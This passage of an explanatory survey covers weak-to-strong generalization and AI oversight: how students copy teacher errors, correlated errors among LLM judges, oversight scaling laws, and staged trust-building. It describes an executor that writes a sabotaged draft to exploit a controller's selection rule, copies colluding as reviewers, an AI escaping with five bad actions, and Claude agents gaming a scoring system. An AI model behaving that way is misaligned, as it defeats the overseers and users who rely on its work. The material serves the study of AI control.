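A student trained on unlimited labels until it fits them perfectly would reproduce all its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw some of this imitation in practice. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

More recent theory explains which mistakes get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a simple student that can represent only some patterns. It copies the part of the teacher's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest:

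teacher's error = copied part + filtered part

student's error = copied part + A

A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, so the student beats its teacher only if it filters out more than A of the teacher's error. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit A = 2 if the student copies 1 of the 5 in the first case and 4 in the second. The most accurate teacher is therefore not necessarily the best one.

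Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data is not always enough to determine which teacher to use. Comparing several teachers reveals where they differ, but not the errors they all share. A small number of correct labels can supply the missing information, so the billing company would need some repairs that people have checked thoroughly.

Other analyses identify further conditions:

- The number of labels can matter. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat a teacher of the same kind and size, but only within a certain range. Too few labels teach it too little, and too many pass on the teacher's errors. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar decline in language models.
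- Long training can have the same effect as too many labels, according to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).
- A misleading pattern may be more common in one model's training data than in the other's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the student can then fail to improve on its teacher even with unlimited labels.
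- The teacher may be unable to represent something the task requires. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that this puts a ceiling on the student, although the student can still filter out the teacher's random noise.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in the best case the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error brings a hundredfold reduction in the student's. They also find conditions with no improvement. All these proofs concern much simpler models than the billing executor, so they are useful for deciding what to look for but not for predicting its results.

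### Better labels and better methods

One way to keep a student from copying the teacher's errors is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its answers was correct. They trained the student only on the highest-scoring answers. In one test, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6% on general-knowledge questions. Its student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 86.0% when trained on unfiltered labels, 87.1% when trained on filtered labels and 87.0% when trained on correct answers.

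A weakness of PGR is that it includes ability the student had before training. Here the student scored 79.4% untrained, which would already count as a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 87% without filtering and 101% with it. Percentages from the two measures are not comparable. Their method needs correct labels from a related task, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed.

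Preference data, where Burns and colleagues had poor results, may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days.

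The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method the agents found failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how they scored against the correct answers. A company supervising work it doesn't understand would not have these scores.

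These methods would help the billing company train a model, but they do not help a fixed controller assess a draft. The company could train a strong model as a better judge, but it would then have to decide whether to trust that judge.

### When judge and executor make the same mistakes

A judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. In the earlier example, independent tests that passed 20% of bad drafts left a 2.3% risk of a broken release. If whoever writes the tests shares the executor's misunderstandings, and 60% of bad drafts pass, the risk rises to 6.6%, about twice the level at which the controller should call a person.

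Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

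Kim and colleagues also show that a judge misgrades other models when it marks them against its own answers. It scores weaker models too high because it accepts wrong answers that match its own, and stronger models too low because it rejects correct answers that differ from its own. A judge that is right 70% of the time would give a perfect model a score of 70%. A controller that judged drafts this way would reject the executor's correct work whenever its own answer was wrong.

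Judges also favour models that resemble them. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. In weak-to-strong training, the student improved more when it and its teacher made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explain part of this link, but a weaker one remained after the researchers controlled for them.

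Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table gives their results on 400 pairs of replies, where each judge had to pick the better one.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
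|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| The six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The errors of a frontier model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07, which is encouraging because a small controller may not share a large executor's blind spots. However, when asked to compare the replies directly, the five small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, which is too unreliable for approving a release. Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions, and more expensive versions did not remove the problem.

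These studies cover honest mistakes, not deliberate attempts to exploit a judge's blind spots.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight against opponents instructed to defeat it. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

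P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − overseer)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, it falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared skill in each game with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies. The last column shows the estimated success rate of oversight against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability.

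| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a hidden killer by discussion | both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge decides which of two debaters is right | judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find a fault planted in a program | attackers improve much faster | 10.0% |
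| Wargames | stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The other three figures are far too low for serious use, and all four already assume the best number of intermediate overseers.

Backdoor Code is the most relevant game for the billing company, but its 10.0% is an extrapolation from fitted lines. Among the models that played, even the strongest attackers rarely won much more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. But the backdoors were often obvious to people, and real sabotage could span several files. The models had also been instructed to deceive, and all of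 them are now well behind the frontier.

The games suggest that task design matters as well as the gap in ability. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. The billing company can bring its task closer to this by keeping some tests hidden and running the executor in a sealed copy.

In newer measurements, too, general ability only partly explains how well a model monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors, and they fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible performance. The shortfall had no clear link to a model's capability, although nine models are too few to detect a modest one. Giving the monitors an explicit procedure removed 61% of the shortfall. A billing controller might also do better with a specific instruction, such as to compare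 the changed files with the part of the software that the complaint concerns.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) measured live supervision of agents that handle tasks such as refunds and emails, where the supervisor could step in at checkpoints. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a net gain of 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 27.5, a difference too small to separate them. The other three supervisors, including GPT-6.1 Sol, were at least six points behind. The two leaders also reasoned at much greater length at each checkpoint, so how much a supervisor reasons may matter as much as which model it is.

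Supervisors raised false alarms in 8% of the successful runs they reviewed from weaker agents and in 18% of those from a Qwen agent. This could mean that good work by a more capable agent looks more suspicious, but *ReplayRCA* did not match the numbers of successes and failures across agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence of how a controller with eight billion would perform.

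### A limit on the harm from choosing badly

If a weak controller can't judge drafts reliably, it helps to know how much damage its choices can do. Suppose the executor writes n drafts, each with probability p of being harmful, and the controller has to publish one. Then

P(the chosen draft is harmful) ≤ np

The proof is short:

1. The controller can publish a harmful draft only if at least one of the n drafts is harmful.
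2. The chance that at least one is harmful is no more than the sum of the separate chances, p + p + … + p = np.

If each of four drafts has a probability p of 0.1% of being harmful, the chance that the controller publishes a harmful one is at most 0.4%. If the drafts are independent, a controller that always picks the worst one publishes a harmful draft with probability 1 − 0.999⁴, which is just under 0.4%. One that picks at random does so 0.1% of the time. A perfect controller does so only when all four are harmful, which has a probability of about one in a trillion.

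The bound therefore holds however bad the controller is, even if an attacker has taken it over, provided that it can only choose.

The limit grows with every draft the controller receives, including those it rejects. A controller that may request new drafts until it accepts one could receive 1,000, which would make np 100%. Over 200 complaints, giving the worst controller four drafts per complaint instead of one would raise its chance of publishing at least one harmful draft from 18% to 55%.

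### Why the bound fails against a strategic proposer

The bound is useful only if the company knows p. Suppose it measures p as 0.1% in an evaluation where the executor has no information about how the controller chooses. In live work, the executor infers that the controller always takes the shortest draft that passes the tests. It then writes three sound drafts and a shorter, sabotaged one.

The controller picks the sabotaged draft every time, so the rate of harm is 100% instead of at most 0.4%. The inequality still holds, but a quarter of the drafts are now harmful, so its upper bound is 4 × 25% = 100%, which no longer limits the rate of harm. The company mistakenly treated p as a fixed property of the executor, when the executor could change it.

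An executor could do this less often, for only one complaint in 1,000. Then 0.025% of its drafts would be harmful, well below the rate the company measured. The controller would publish a harmful draft for 0.1% of complaints, four times as often as picking at random would. The bound also doesn't account for how much damage each harmful draft does.

Choosing at random among acceptable drafts would make sabotage less certain to succeed, but the executor could respond by sabotaging all four. Using four separate copies of the model doesn't guarantee that the drafts will fail independently either. Copies with the same weights may misread a complaint in the same way, and copies with the same aims might sabotage the same kinds of job without communicating. Even with a perfect controller, the risk would then be close to p, not one in a trillion.

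### The objection that oversight needs superhuman work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a broader objection in an essay on controlling the options available to AI systems. A system far more capable than people may use strategies that no person could anticipate or recognise in progress. Carlsmith argues that people would probably need superhuman help to block such strategies reliably.

In the billing design, people try to anticipate harm when they write the menu, and the controller tries to recognise it during the work. Carlsmith points out that recognition is easier, because an overseer only has to notice the strategy in use, while a designer has to close off every strategy in advance. In a small example from Wen and colleagues' experiment, Claude agents found ways to cheat the scoring system, such as submitting both possible answers to a question to see which raised the score. The researchers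 had predicted none of these tricks but understood them once they saw them. People may not be able to do the same with the tricks of more capable systems.

A reviewer who can recognise bad actions must also check often enough and early enough to stop them. Carlsmith describes a system that needs only five bad actions to escape. If people review one action in 1,000, the chance that they review none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. Even if they catch one, it may be too late to stop the rest.

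The company could ask another copy of the executor to do the reviewing, but Carlsmith considers it extremely risky to rely on untrusted systems for this, because the reviewer might collude with the model it reviews. People can plant fake bad actions to test whether the reviewer reports them, but preventing a superintelligent reviewer from colluding would itself require superhuman work.

### Building trust in stages

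A common reply, which Carlsmith also considers the most promising route, is to build up to the necessary ability in stages. People vet a controller slightly better than the present one, then use it to help vet the next, and so on until one is good enough to oversee the executor.

Engels and colleagues work out when this helps. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the final opponent is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill both as overseer and as opponent. The table divides the gap into equal stages. An advantage of 300 means that an overseer is rated 300 points higher in the game than an equally capable opponent.

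| Stages | No advantage | Advantage of 300 | Advantage of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 25% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 26% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 24% | 75% |

Stages help only when the task favours the overseer. Otherwise, adding a stage makes the outcome worse, because it creates another chance to fail without making the individual contests easy enough to compensate. Even with an advantage of 600 points, oversight fails at least a quarter of the time. The calculation treats the contests as independent, but a controller that shares its predecessor's blind spots may pass them on.

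Experiments with training in stages have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues got better chess results by putting two models between the teacher and the final student, but this helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who filtered the labels at each stage, found that gains built up from one student to the next.

In both cases, success meant accuracy. A controller also has to be trustworthy, and a student can surpass its teacher at chess without giving anyone a reason to trust it. People can trust the first controller largely because it is too weak to plan and hide a scheme. That reason disappears as later controllers become more capable, so people need new evidence at each stage that the next controller is not working against them. Carlsmith therefore sees restrictions on a system's options as most useful with early, weaker systems,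 whose work could help people learn to control the motivations of later ones. On this view, people need a mature science of controlling AI motivations by the time they build superintelligence.
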